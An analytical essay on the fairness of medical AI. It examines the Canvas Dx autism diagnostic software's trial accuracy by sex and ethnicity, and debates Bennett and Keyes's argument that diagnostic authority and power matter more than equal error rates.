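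The main argument for counting people is that a group missing from the data cannot show that it is being harmed. KFF's *Disappearing Federal Data* warns that without adequate data, "health needs and disparities may remain unseen and unaddressed". Researchers at Vanderbilt University used one of the programs that infer gender and found that 14% of the transgender patients it identified were living with HIV. That figure may not represent transgender people as a whole, but a clinic that didn't try to count them would have no figure to use in arguing for better services.

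Some of the risks are avoidable. A doctor interpreting a blood test may need to know about a patient's hormones but not their gender identity. Researchers checking whether software works for transgender people need to know participants' gender identity but can keep it out of the participants' ordinary medical records. Walston and colleagues suggest using separate benchmark datasets when a hospital's own records lack demographic details. If 10% of transgender people have the disease, researchers could get 150 cases from 1,500 transgender volunteers instead of searching 300,000 patients' records. They could ask the volunteers for consent and tell them who would use the results.

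## Autism software: accuracy for girls, boys and ethnic groups

Autism is a developmental condition that affects how people communicate and relate to others, and it usually involves repetitive behaviour or intense interests. No scan or blood test detects it, so clinicians diagnose it by observing the child and questioning the parents. American families wait about three years between their first concern and a diagnosis, and longer if the child is a girl or is not white, according to *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022).

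In June 2021 the FDA authorised Canvas Dx, software to help doctors diagnose autism in children aged 18 months to five years. Its maker, the Californian company Cognoa, promoted it partly by pointing to its data. The company blamed disparities in autism diagnosis largely on a lack of female and diverse participants in research, and said it had trained its algorithm on data that were diverse in race, gender, education and socioeconomic status (Cognoa, 2021). The main trial of Canvas Dx also reported accuracy by sex and ethnic group, which most published tests of radiology software do not.

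### How Canvas Dx works

A parent answers 18 or 21 questions on a phone, depending on the child's age, and uploads two home videos of up to five minutes each. A trained analyst watches the videos and answers another 28 or 33 questions about the child's behaviour. A doctor who has met the child, in person or by video call, answers 13 or 15 more. Topics include eye contact, pretend play, speech and repetitive movements.

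The software uses decision trees to convert these 64 answers into a score. A decision tree sorts children by one answer after another, for example by whether they make eye contact and then by whether they play with other children. During training, the program adds small trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and combines their outputs. The result is positive if the score is above an upper threshold, negative if it is below a lower one, and indeterminate if it is in between. In that case, the doctor has to investigate further.

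Cognoa and the FDA agreed that more than 65% of positive results and more than 85% of negative results had to be correct. The company then adjusted the two thresholds to meet these standards. Moving the thresholds further apart makes the positive and negative results more reliable but leaves more children without an answer. The standards applied to all children together, not to girls and boys separately.

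The software's questions were developed from older diagnostic tools. *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* reports that Cognoa's early research reduced a standard 93-item interview with parents to seven items, which classified autism with 99.9% accuracy. Ten or fewer of the 29 items in the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), a structured session with the child, achieved 97% accuracy. The training data came from thousands of children of both sexes whose diagnoses were based on standardised tools, so the labels may include any mistakes those tools make about girls.

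### The main trial

Megerian and colleagues, who included Cognoa's founder and its chief medical officer, tested the software at 14 sites in six American states. The 425 children who completed the trial had no autism diagnosis, but a parent or doctor was worried about their development. Girls made up 36% of them.

For the reference standard, a specialist examined each child. A second specialist then reviewed the medical history and a video of the examination without knowing the first one's conclusion. If they disagreed, a third specialist reviewed the case and the majority decided.

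| Software's result | Autistic | Another developmental condition | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 0 | 78 |
| Indeterminate | 58 | 206 | 26 | 290 |
| Negative | 1 | 42 | 14 | 57 |
| Total | 122 | 263 | 40 | 425 |

The trial's main figures, a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 78.9%, cover only the 135 children with a positive or negative result. They leave out the 68% of children whose result was indeterminate, including 58 of the 122 autistic children. The software identified 52% of all the autistic children in the trial.

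Megerian and colleagues defend the indeterminate result as a safeguard, and write that without it sensitivity would fall to 51.6% and specificity to 18.5%. Those are worst-case figures, which could both be true only if the software guessed wrong for all 290 children with indeterminate results. In The Transmitter's *Green light for diagnostic autism app raises questions, concerns*, two researchers were less comfortable with so many indeterminate results. Matthew Goodwin of Northeastern University warned that care could be delayed for autistic children whose parents did not seek another evaluation. Stephen Sheinkopf of Brown University thought the software might serve as a second-stage screening tool but was cautious about using it as a formal diagnostic test.

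### Girls and boys

The trial's results by sex are below. The last three rows leave out children with indeterminate results, as does the base rate.

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the trial | 154 | 271 |
| Indeterminate results | 109 (71%) | 181 (67%) |
| Base rate | 13 of 45 (29%) | 51 of 90 (57%) |
| Sensitivity | 12 of 13 (92%) | 51 of 51 (100%) |
| Specificity | 24 of 32 (75%) | 32 of 39 (82%) |
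| PPV | 12 of 20 (60%) | 51 of 58 (88%) |

Positive results were wrong for eight of the 20 girls and seven of the 58 boys who received them. The PPV for girls was 60%, below the 65% that the software had to exceed for all children together, although with so few girls the true figure could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid Validation Study*, gives no results by sex or race.

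Megerian and colleagues reported no difference in performance between the sexes because the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. They also cautioned, correctly, that the trial was too small for statistical conclusions about such groups. Overlapping intervals are weak evidence that two groups are alike. If two estimates are equally precise, their intervals overlap until the estimates are 3.9 standard errors apart, but a difference of 2.8 standard errors is already statistically significant.

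The trial's results for age show that two groups can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. Specificity was 67% for children under three (interval 47% to 83%) and 88% for older children (74% to 96%), and the researchers found the difference significant in a formal test (*p* = 0.03). They did not report such a test for sex.

Girls received 20 of the 78 positive results, so we would expect them to have about four of the 15 false positives, but they had eight. Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for numbers this small, shows that if the false positives were scattered at random among the positive results, a division at least as unlikely as this one would occur about 2% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.02, two-sided).

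That calculation should carry limited weight, because the number was picked for being striking after the results were known. The trial's results cover five measures for each of five characteristics: age, sex, ethnicity, parental education and income. With 25 comparisons, we would expect about one p-value below 0.05 by chance. The differences in sensitivity and specificity between girls and boys are not close to significant.

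Girls also had a lower base rate, which lowers PPV by itself. With the boys' base rate of 57% and their own sensitivity and specificity, the girls' PPV would be

0.923 × 0.567 / (0.923 × 0.567 + 0.25 × 0.433) ≈ 0.83

This is close to the boys' 88%, so the base rate accounts for about 23 of the 28 percentage points between the sexes. Giving boys the girls' base rate instead lowers the boys' PPV to 69% and removes 19 points, so the base rate explains most of the gap in both cases.

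The software's ratios for sensitivity (0.92) and specificity (0.91) are within the range that the Australian hospital study treats as fair, 0.80 to 1.25, but its ratio for PPV (0.68) is below it. To give girls a PPV of 88% without missing more who are autistic, the software would have to raise fewer than two false alarms among the 32 non-autistic girls, instead of eight. More training data from girls would close the gap only if it made the software that much better at distinguishing autism from the other conditions these girls had. Cognoa could instead raise the upper threshold for girls, but then more of them, including some who are autistic, would get an indeterminate result and have to wait for a specialist.

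The published results omit how many of the 58 autistic children with indeterminate results were girls. If ten were, the software identified 52% of autistic girls and 52% of autistic boys. If 20 were, it identified 36% of the girls and 57% of the boys. Sensitivity calculated only from positive and negative results would be the same in both cases.

### Ethnic groups

The results by ethnic group rest on even smaller numbers. Children whose parents reported more than one race or ethnicity count in each.

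| | Black | Hispanic | Non-Hispanic White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children in the trial | 77 | 75 | 259 | 27 |
| Indeterminate results | 65% | 61% | 71% | 70% |
| Sensitivity | 19 of 19 | 14 of 14 | 27 of 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Specificity | 7 of 8 | 10 of 15 | 37 of 47 | 6 of 6 |
| PPV | 19 of 20 | 14 of 19 | 27 of 37 | 2 of 2 |

The software missed no autistic child in three of these groups, but the confidence interval for sensitivity among Hispanic children, based on 14 children, runs from 77% to 100%. The interval for specificity among Black children runs from 47% to 100%. One of the four American Indian children in the trial and neither of the two Pacific Islander children received a positive or negative result.

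Positive results were right more often for Black children (95%) than for White children (73%), and the base rate again explains part of the difference. Among children with a positive or negative result, 70% of Black children and 37% of White children were autistic. If only 37% of these Black children had been autistic, about 83% of their positive results would have been right.

The trial excluded families who did not speak English well enough to take part, so its results for Hispanic children may not apply to those from Spanish-speaking homes. Cognoa has since added a Spanish version.

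### Whether specialists missed autistic girls

All these figures treat the specialists' decisions as correct, but the first two specialists disagreed about 21% of the children. In 57% of those cases, the third specialist agreed with the second. So for about 12% of all the children, two specialists who had seen a video overruled the one who had examined the child. Megerian and colleagues acknowledge that even experienced specialists are often uncertain when diagnosing girls.

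In five of the 15 false positives, one specialist had diagnosed autism but was outvoted. If all five children were girls, reversing those decisions would have raised the girls' PPV to 85%, almost the same as the boys'. If all five were boys, it would have raised the boys' PPV to 97% and widened the gap. Some of the 63 correct positives may also have been split decisions.

Research on autism in girls is another reason to question the base rate. Muiño Tato (2026), in *Systematic Review of Autism in Women*, examined 26 studies and concluded that clinicians diagnose girls later and that standard tools are less sensitive to the ways autism often appears in girls. One study of 4,550 children aged 20 to 40 months found that the ADOS did not measure autism equally well in girls and boys. Another found that girls first diagnosed with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) received their autism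 diagnosis 2.6 years later than other autistic children, and boys 1.5 years later.

In a study of 231 children referred to clinics, repetitive behaviour reported by parents raised the chance of an autism diagnosis less for girls than for boys, while emotional and behavioural problems raised it more. Girls with few emotional or behavioural problems may therefore be easier to overlook. After one clinic was reorganised, its waiting time shortened and its detection of girls improved, with the ratio of boys to girls among the children it diagnosed falling from 5.6 to 2.7. There was no comparison clinic, so the reorganisation may not explain all of the change, but a ratio that can change this much is a poor guide to how common autism is in girls.

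However, a questionnaire about social communication had much the same statistical structure for boys and girls in a very large Norwegian sample. The review's evidence that girls hide their difficulties by imitating others comes mainly from adolescents and adults, and may apply less to the toddlers and young children who use Canvas Dx. The review is also limited because Muiño Tato assessed the studies alone, did not register a protocol in advance and did not search the main medical databases.

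Missed diagnoses matter a lot here. For example, if the specialists overlooked four autistic girls among the 32 they judged not autistic, the effect on the software's accuracy would depend on the results those four received.

| Accuracy for girls | As published | All four had positive results | All four had negative results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 29% | 38% | 38% |
| Sensitivity | 92% | 94% | 71% |
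| Specificity | 75% | 86% | 71% |
| PPV | 60% | 80% | 60% |

As with the chest X-ray labels, the trial cannot reveal mistakes that the software shares with the reference standard. These are a serious concern because the software learned from diagnoses made with standard tools. But the software may recognise some autistic girls whom specialists miss, since home videos may capture behaviour that a child does not show in a clinic.

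Muiño Tato suggests that automated systems could reduce human bias, citing studies that found no significant difference in accuracy by sex. But those studies measured accuracy against human diagnoses, so they cannot show whether the software corrects clinicians' mistakes.

The review also concludes that most of the bias against girls arises before referral, when parents, teachers and doctors decide whether a child needs an assessment. If so, the specialists in the trial may have made fewer mistakes about girls than these findings suggest. But Canvas Dx is meant for children whose development already worries someone, so it cannot help autistic girls who go unnoticed.

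The evidence on ethnic minorities is more mixed than Cognoa's announcement implied. Megerian and colleagues cite research showing that doctors diagnose Black and Hispanic children less often and later. But two analyses of American survey data in Muiño Tato's review found that White children received diagnoses later than minority children, and a study of two urban clinics found no link between ethnicity and age at diagnosis.

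A lower average age at diagnosis does not necessarily mean better care. If doctors recognise only the most obvious cases in one group, and those tend to be diagnosed early, the average leaves out the children they miss. One of the survey analyses found similar overall rates of diagnosis across racial groups. This is evidence against a large difference in missed cases but does not rule one out, because nobody knows the true rates of autism in each group.

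### Later studies

In 2025 a team that included two Cognoa employees and the company's co-founder published results for the first 254 children whose doctors had prescribed Canvas Dx. The software gave a positive or negative result for 63% of them, twice the share in the trial, and 92% of its positive results were correct (its PPV). But 55% of these children were autistic, compared with 29% in the trial, and PPV rises with the share of children who are autistic. The PPV for girls rose from 60% in the trial to 86%, even though their specificity hardly changed, from 75% to 72%.

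Girls again had a lower PPV than boys (86% and 95%) and a lower specificity (72% and 87%), and again neither difference was statistically significant. In the two studies combined, 13 of 50 non-autistic girls (26%) and 11 of 70 non-autistic boys (16%) had false positives. Chance could still explain that difference, and the studies are not strictly comparable. The main trial had 32 non-autistic girls with a positive or negative result, but researchers would need about 260 such children of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

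The specialists who supplied the reference standard for the 254 children used the same questionnaires and videos as the software. They never met the children, so they could not notice anything the questionnaires and videos had left out. The researchers had no data on race.

In *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device*, Sohl, Linstead and colleagues (2025) tested the software with 80 children and seven primary care doctors. Cognoa, which employed some of the researchers, sponsored the study. The software gave 42 children a positive or negative result, and the doctors' diagnoses agreed with every one. However, the doctors saw the results before making their diagnoses. Only two of the 42 results were negative, so the reported specificity of 100% is based on only two children.

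Sohl and colleagues found no significant difference by sex or ethnicity in how often the software gave a positive or negative result. This comparison does not show whether the results were equally accurate across these groups. About 88% of the children's caregivers were White, and the researchers recommend larger studies with more diverse participants.

*Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, November 2026) covers 28 children at a specialist clinic in Washington, DC. None of the three researchers lists an affiliation with Cognoa. Only three of the children were recorded as White and not Hispanic, so the group was far more diverse than in the previous study. But it included just seven girls, and the researchers considered the groups too small to compare accuracy by sex or ethnicity. Among the 22 children with a positive or negative result,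 the software correctly identified 16 of the 17 who were autistic and four of the five who were not.

The specialists in this study also knew the software's result. Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that this could have introduced incorporation bias, which occurs when a test's result influences the reference standard used to judge it. They nevertheless say the main trial showed consistent performance across sex, race and ethnicity. Megerian and colleagues had reported only that they detected no difference, and the trial was too small to rule one out.

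The software may also change before anyone completes a larger trial. In April 2025 the FDA cleared a plan that lets Cognoa update the model and its thresholds. According to Innolitics, the clearance relied on the original trial instead of a new clinical study. Narrowing the gap between the thresholds would give more children an answer but could also produce more false positives. The company's analysts estimated that giving 81% of the 254 children a positive or negative result, instead of 63%, would have increased false positives from nine to 22. They did not estimate how many of the additional false positives would have been girls.

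## Autism: who has the authority to diagnose and who lives with the result

Even a perfectly accurate autism test would not settle who may use it, who may dispute the result or what happens to the child afterwards. Bennett and Keyes argue that justice for autistic people depends on these questions. They are concerned with diagnostic authority, the recognised power to decide whether someone has a condition, with the effects that follow from that decision.

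They made the argument at a 2019 workshop on AI fairness for disabled people, two years before the FDA authorised Canvas Dx. It concerned experimental software that looks for autism in children's facial expressions, displays of emotion and repetitive behaviour. They call fairness "an improvement over inaction", but argue that researchers who only diversify the data leave the more serious harms unaddressed.

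### The argument step by step

The paper is short and does not number its premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A formal diagnosis controls access to support, so whoever can give or refuse one has power over autistic people.
2. Software trained on existing diagnoses strengthens this arrangement, because it makes the formal route look like the only legitimate way to be autistic.
3. The software adds technical and scientific authority to the authority that doctors already have.
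4. What patients say about themselves therefore carries less weight.
5. A diagnosis can bring harm as well as help.
6. Making the software equally accurate for every group changes none of this.

The last step does not fully follow from the first. If children need a diagnosis to get speech therapy, those whose diagnosis is missed go without it, so equal accuracy matters a great deal. Suppose software misses 10 of every 100 autistic boys and 30 of every 100 autistic girls. Lowering the girls' figure to 10 would get therapy for 20 more of every 100 autistic girls. It would not help the children the software still misses, or children who struggle to speak but are not autistic. Bennett and Keyes want researchers to question arrangements like the rule that ties therapy to a diagnosis, which better software would leave in place.

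Their most original argument is that people lose power in the clinic because they are patients, whatever their sex or race, so comparing groups can miss the problem. If doctors discounted every patient's account equally, the measured gap between groups would be zero.

The fourth step is a prediction about behaviour. Bennett and Keyes support it with research on how medicine acquires authority, but they cite no study of families who had used diagnostic software. The best evidence for the prediction comes from another part of medicine, opioid prescribing.

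### Face analysis since 2019

Many teams trained neural networks on a set of more than 2,900 photographs of children labelled autistic or not autistic. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*, the publisher believes a retired computer scientist copied the pictures from autism websites and elsewhere online. Nobody had verified the diagnoses or obtained consent from the children's guardians. These problems are more basic than unequal accuracy. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks* reports that at least 90 publications cite a version of the dataset.

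A developer could have made this collection more diverse by copying more pictures of girls and Black children from similar websites. But nobody would have known which of those children were autistic either, and more families would have lost control of their children's photographs.

The retractions do not discredit studies of children with confirmed diagnoses, but facial expressions alone may be weak evidence of autism. Rasool and Washington (2026), in *Balancing Human and AI Features for Digital Autism Diagnostics from Home Videos*, tested software that reads emotions from faces, using videos of 50 autistic and 50 non-autistic children. Its AUC was 0.54, barely better than chance. The AUC rose to 0.76 when crowd workers instead annotated the 597 of 1,000 frames that the software could not read or read with less than 90% confidence. The researchers call the results exploratory and do not claim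 that the human annotations caused the improvement. If the annotations did cause it, much of the system's "technical" authority would belong to workers whom the family never meets.

Developers of newer tools emphasise access. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania use video to measure how well children imitate movements, which *How AI could make autism screening more accessible* (Pappas, 2026) presents as a new way to assess for autism. The researchers told a local television station that they want to give clinics, schools and families a faster tool, not replace physicians (*University of Pennsylvania researchers develop AI tool to help speed autism evaluations*, 6abc, 2026). Guillermo Sapiro, who worked on one of the early studies that Bennett and Keyes cite, is still active in the field. *Digital screening tool distinguishes autism from ADHD* (Princeton Engineering, 2026) reports that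 a tool linked to him can identify autism in children who also have ADHD. If schools adopt such tools, teachers will gain influence over who gets a diagnosis, but it is less clear that autistic people will.

### Hoffmann on fairness and Conrad on medicine

Bennett and Keyes take their account of fairness from Anna Lauren Hoffmann and credit her with four objections to the concept. First, fairness is meant to improve the position of disadvantaged people, but it leaves out what the advantaged should give up. Second, it requires traits that are clear enough for a computer to record. Third, it deals with one identity at a time, although a Black woman may face treatment that neither Black men nor white women face. Fourth, it covers particular goods, such as jobs, but not the standards of normality that affect people everywhere.

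*Where fairness fails* (Hoffmann, 2019) names three limits, drawn from criticism of American anti-discrimination law. Two of them, thinking about one identity at a time and attending to a narrow set of goods, closely match the summary. The third is the search for a culprit. Courts looked for a prejudiced individual and ignored the conditions around that person, and Hoffmann thinks computer scientists make the same mistake when they look for a bad dataset or algorithm. A team that finds too few girls in its autism data can correct the shortage without asking why a child needs a diagnosis to get help.

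She also objects to equal error rates, because the same mistake harms some people more than others. Even if the software makes wrong decisions equally often for rich and poor, a richer person is more likely to have the time and money to contest one. She does not regard any of these limits as "absolute or impossible to overcome", but her later work is less hopeful about the usual remedy. In *Terms of Inclusion*, Hoffmann argues that talk of inclusion can reinforce unequal relationships between the owners of data technologies and the people they include. Autistic people could supply every case in a training set and still have no say in how a company uses the data.

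The idea that diagnosis is a form of power comes from older sociology. Conrad (1992), in *Medicalization and Social Control*, describes medicalisation as the process by which non-medical problems become medical ones, usually illnesses or disorders. In his account, the greatest power is the authority to define behaviours and people, and it works at three levels. People may adopt a medical vocabulary without involving a doctor. An organisation may adopt a medical approach and use doctors as gatekeepers for benefits, while other staff do the daily work. Or a doctor may diagnose a patient directly.

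Conrad's levels help to show what software can change. If a school assigns classroom assistants only to children with an autism diagnosis, using a program instead of a specialist to make the diagnosis changes what happens in the consulting room, but not the school's rule or its medical definition of who needs help.

Critics of this tradition say that it exaggerates how far medicine has spread. Some add that if all knowledge is a social product, so is sociologists' knowledge, which gives them no grounds for calling a diagnosis an invention. Conrad partly agrees, accepting that showing how people came to regard something as a disease does not show that they were wrong. His definition of medicalisation also includes epilepsy.

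Bennett and Keyes go further than Conrad, citing research that found little validity in the diagnostic systems developers use as their baseline. If that research is right, a high sensitivity means little for any group. Specialists do agree more often than they would by chance. In the main Canvas Dx trial, the first two agreed on 79% of the children, compared with the 59% expected if each had diagnosed autism in 29% of children at random. But they could agree because they learned the same habits, so this shows only that the diagnosis is fairly consistent.

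Conrad also admits that researchers in his field have proposed few workable alternatives to the medical approach. Bennett and Keyes likewise do not explain how anyone would allocate scarce support without a diagnosis.

### Whose accounts researchers use

*Automating autism* (Keyes, 2020) examines how developers write about autistic people. Keyes, who writes as an autistic person, collected 82 papers on automated diagnosis or screening by starting with papers that mentioned both autism and machine learning and following the citations between them.

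Many of the researchers wanted to replace conversations with doctors, which they considered slow, expensive and subjective. The personal accounts they did use came mostly from families. One team called the parents "participants", although its data covered autistic people up to age 17. Another designed its app for parents, caregivers and health professionals, not for people who wondered whether they were autistic. Keyes concludes that this literature portrays autistic people as unable to understand or report their own minds, and asks whose view would prevail if an autistic person disputed an algorithm's result.

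Keyes uses this to object to AI ethics in general. The usual safeguards, such as accountability and transparency, work only if the people a system harms can complain and be taken seriously. Developers who assume that autistic people lack self-knowledge dismiss their complaints in advance.

Keyes interpreted selected passages from the 82 papers but did not count how many took each view, so the study cannot show how common the attitude is. It also did not follow any patients. A toddler cannot describe their own social development, so software for toddlers has to rely on parents and observers. The objection is much stronger for teenagers and adults.

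Some recent research still leaves autistic people out. *Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Powered Tools for Early Autism Screening in Egypt* (2026) reports focus groups with 28 health workers and 21 parents of autistic children, but included no one as an autistic participant. In the Harvard Gazette's *Why AI fairness conversations must include disabled people*, the lawyer and researcher Maitreya Shah wonders whether autistic people want technology that diagnoses autism. "No one asks them," he says. Researchers can at least ask autistic adults what they want. For *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), a study of how chatbots advise users who say they are autistic, an autistic researcher interviewed 11 autistic adults about the answers they would want.

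### Whether doctors believe the patient or the score

Keyes describes a kind of harm that the philosopher Miranda Fricker named epistemic injustice. *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* quotes her definition: "a wrong done to someone specifically in their capacity as a knower". It can be testimonial, when a listener's prejudice makes them believe a speaker less than they should. It can also be hermeneutical, when prejudice has left a society without the concepts that people need to make sense of their experience.

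Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, applies the first idea to American software that estimates a patient's risk of misusing opioids. In July 2020 a hospital discharged a woman named Kathryn, who was still unwell, after the software gave her high risk scores. Pharmacies also refused to serve her. She knew she had never misused drugs but could not get the decision changed.

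Pozzi notes that doctors often cannot see pain, so they have to decide whether to believe the patient. A score looks objective, and doctors come to use it as a sign of whether the patient is trustworthy. But the score comes from patterns in other people's records, and the company does not reveal how it weighs them. Pozzi argues that such a score gives doctors no good reason to believe a patient less, though they can still disbelieve someone for sound reasons without committing an injustice. BMJ's *How much credibility does my testimony deserve?* (2023) adds that software spreads the harm much more widely than a single prejudiced doctor could.

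Burns, in *The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains*, replies that nearly all these criticisms apply to people too. Doctors dismissed women's pain long before software scored it. Researchers could examine a well-designed program, correct it and check that it treats similar patients alike, but nobody can inspect a doctor's biases at a given moment. Burns concedes that the current opioid programs may not meet this standard, and that even good software would leave power relations unresolved.

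The two positions are compatible because Burns describes software that developers could build, while Pozzi describes software that hospitals already use and patients cannot challenge. Kathryn needed both a better program and somebody with the power to overrule it.

Unlike the opioid scores, the autism software Canvas Dx bases its result partly on parents' answers. But the questions are fixed, so a parent who has noticed something else can tell only the doctor. *The ethical application of artificial intelligence in digital health*, which discusses patients with high blood pressure in the lungs, warns that formal systems easily overlook caregivers' practical knowledge when they favour clinical signals.

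The concept of hermeneutical injustice can support either side of the argument about autism diagnosis. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* warns that clinicians may force patients' experiences into an established diagnostic framework, which could limit how patients understand themselves. But Fricker's own example is sexual harassment, which women found much harder to describe or protest against before the term existed. An adult who has always felt different from other people may find the word "autistic" useful in the same way, and for that person the injustice is not having a diagnosis.

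### Moving authority to family doctors

The strongest practical reply to Bennett and Keyes is that authority over autism diagnosis already rests with too few people. Specialists are scarce and families wait years. Software that helped family doctors diagnose autism would spread that authority, and many parents would find it easier to argue with a doctor they know than with a specialist they meet once.

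This could affect waiting times. At a hypothetical clinic that assesses 20 children a week, receives 25 referrals a week and has 1,000 children on its list, a new patient waits about 50 weeks.

| | Referrals a week | Settled by family doctors | Sent to the clinic | Wait after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 25 | 0 | 25 | 63 weeks |
| Software, same demand | 25 | 10 | 15 | 37 weeks |
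| Software, higher demand | 35 | 14 | 21 | About 53 weeks |

In the second row, family doctors settle 40% of cases and the clinic's waiting list shrinks by five children a week. In the third, the easier route attracts more families, so the clinic's list grows slightly even though doctors diagnose far more children. Those children may then join a waiting list for therapy.

The study by Sohl and colleagues shows that primary care doctors can use Canvas Dx in this way, though the software gave no answer for nearly half of their patients. The study had no independent reference standard, so it cannot show how many children such doctors would misdiagnose.

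Family doctors would also share their new authority with a company. Cognoa chooses the questions in the software, and the FDA has cleared a plan that lets the company adjust the thresholds. Adjusting a threshold changes which children get a diagnosis, without any decision by their doctors or parents. A family doctor who understands the software poorly may feel less able than a specialist to disagree with its result. Primary-care doctors in the skin disease experiment seem to have had this difficulty with unfamiliar suggestions. So the software could reduce specialists' power without giving patients much more.

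### Diagnosing oneself

Bennett and Keyes object to the idea that a formal diagnosis is the only legitimate way to be autistic. Many autistic adults agree and accept self-diagnosis, in which people conclude that they are autistic without a clinician's confirmation. Its defenders point out that assessments for adults can be expensive and hard to find, and that clinicians are more likely to miss autism in women. Adults also know things about their childhoods and inner lives that no observer can see. Some have good reason to keep a diagnosis out of their records.

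Critics reply that anxiety, ADHD and the effects of trauma can resemble autism, and that someone who settles on the wrong explanation may miss a treatment that would help. They also worry about where people get their information. Aragon-Guevara and colleagues (2023) rated 133 popular TikTok videos about autism and judged 41% inaccurate and another 32% overgeneralised. These ratings do not show how often people who diagnose themselves are wrong.

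The share of positive results that are correct depends heavily on how common autism is among the people who take the test. Suppose an online questionnaire has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If 2% of the people who take it are autistic, only about 8% of its positive results are correct. If the people who take it already have good reason to suspect autism, and 40% of them are autistic, about 73% are correct. A questionnaire that would be useless for screening the public could still be informative for someone who has wondered for years whether they are autistic.

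How much proof of autism an organization should ask for depends on what it will use the answer to decide. Daivergent, a company that hires autistic people to label data for AI, did not require medical documents when Keyes looked at its registration process. Participants in the interview study of chatbots did not need a formal diagnosis, but they were asked how they had come to identify as autistic and took a ten-question test of autistic traits. A discussion group has even less reason to check, while a public agency with a limited budget for therapy has more, because wrongly accepting one applicant may leave another without a place.

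Self-diagnosis also affects what developers can learn. Bennett and Keyes note that disabled people choose strategically whether to disclose a disability, which makes the data inconsistent. A training set of formally diagnosed people leaves out those who avoided or could not afford an assessment, and any of them who end up in a comparison group are counted as not autistic.

### What a diagnosis brings

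Developers of autism software assume that earlier diagnosis is better, while Bennett and Keyes argue that it may do harm. The evidence does not fully support either view. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel of experts, found too little evidence to weigh the benefits and harms of screening toddlers when neither parents nor doctors had any concerns. The American Academy of Pediatrics nevertheless recommends screening every child at 18 and 24 months. Cognoa designed Canvas Dx for children whom someone is already worried about, so the panel's conclusion does not apply to them.

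Early help also does not have to depend on an early diagnosis. Whitehouse and colleagues (2021) ran a trial in Australia with about 100 babies who showed early signs of autism but had no diagnosis. Half the families joined a programme that used video to help parents recognise and respond to their baby's signals. At age three, 3 of 45 children in the programme met the criteria for autism, compared with 9 of 44 who received usual care. The numbers are small, and some autistic people would not count fewer diagnoses as a benefit in itself.

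Knowing about the diagnosis may have benefits of its own. Oredipe and colleagues (2023) surveyed 78 autistic university students and found that those who had learned they were autistic at a younger age reported a better quality of life. Families who tell their children early may differ in other ways that affect quality of life, and the survey did not include autistic people who did not reach university.

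Bennett and Keyes are only partly right that diagnosis controls access to support. American insurers usually require a diagnosis before paying for autism therapy. But federal law lets infants and toddlers with developmental delays receive early-intervention services without an autism diagnosis, and schools do their own assessments. When support depends on a child's abilities rather than a diagnosis, a wrong answer from diagnostic software does less harm.

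The support itself can be controversial. Keyes criticises applied behaviour analysis, a common therapy that trains children to change their behaviour. The punishments Keyes describes range from withholding food or touch to electric shocks at one centre in Massachusetts. That centre is an extreme case, and many therapists now rely on rewards. Critics also object to the aim of making children look less autistic, even when the methods are gentler.

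In their most serious charge, Bennett and Keyes connect the autism label with the murder of autistic children in so-called mercy killings. Such killings have happened, but the paper offers no evidence that a formal diagnosis makes them more likely. A parent who despairs of a child's behaviour knows about it whether or not the child has been diagnosed.

Immigration rules show more clearly how a correct diagnosis can do harm. Australia refuses many visas when it expects an applicant's health and care costs to exceed a threshold, which it raised from A$51,000 to A$86,000 in July 2024. Relatives usually have to meet the health requirement too, so a whole family can be refused because one child is autistic, and that family could be better off with a false negative. Canada has a similar rule but relaxed it in 2018 and stopped counting the cost of special education.

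A diagnosis can also put someone's records in a government database. In April 2025 the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Jay Bhattacharya, described a plan to combine medical records, insurance claims and other data for autism research, and mentioned a registry. After protests from autistic people and their families, the health department said it was not creating an autism registry, but the research plan went ahead. In May the NIH and the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid announced a partnership to study the records of enrollees with an autism diagnosis, and in September the NIH awarded about $50 million to 13 projects. Illinois responded to the plan in May with an order restricting how its agencies collect and share data about autism.

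Researchers could use such records to study girls and ethnic minorities, who seldom appear in smaller datasets. But the people in these records sought a diagnosis to get help, and most had no chance to refuse the use of their records for research. The records do not include autistic people who avoided diagnosis.

### Three meanings of "fairness metrics cannot capture power"

People who cite Bennett and Keyes sometimes say that fairness metrics cannot capture power. They may mean only that the standard measures leave it out, which is true. A group's sensitivity and specificity are calculated only from which members have the condition and what result each gets, so they don't include who set the threshold or whether anyone can overrule the software. One clinic might treat a negative result as a suggestion, while another might let an insurer use it to refuse therapy. If the software gave the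 same results in both clinics, its sensitivity and specificity would also be the same.

People can count many of the effects of power, so the much stronger claim that no measure could track it is doubtful. The table gives a hypothetical example for two groups of autistic children.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic children tested | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong negative results | 10 | 10 |
| Families who challenge the result | 8 | 4 |
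| Results that a doctor overturns | 6 | 1 |
| Autistic children still without a diagnosis | 4 | 9 |
| Average wait for a second opinion | 2 months | 9 months |
| Average cost to the family | $200 | $1,500 |

The software has a sensitivity of 90% in both groups. After the appeals, 96% of the autistic children in Group A have a diagnosis, compared with 91% in Group B. These figures illustrate Hoffmann's objection to equal error rates, and a hospital could collect all of them. It could also record how often doctors overrule the software and whether they do so more readily for some families.

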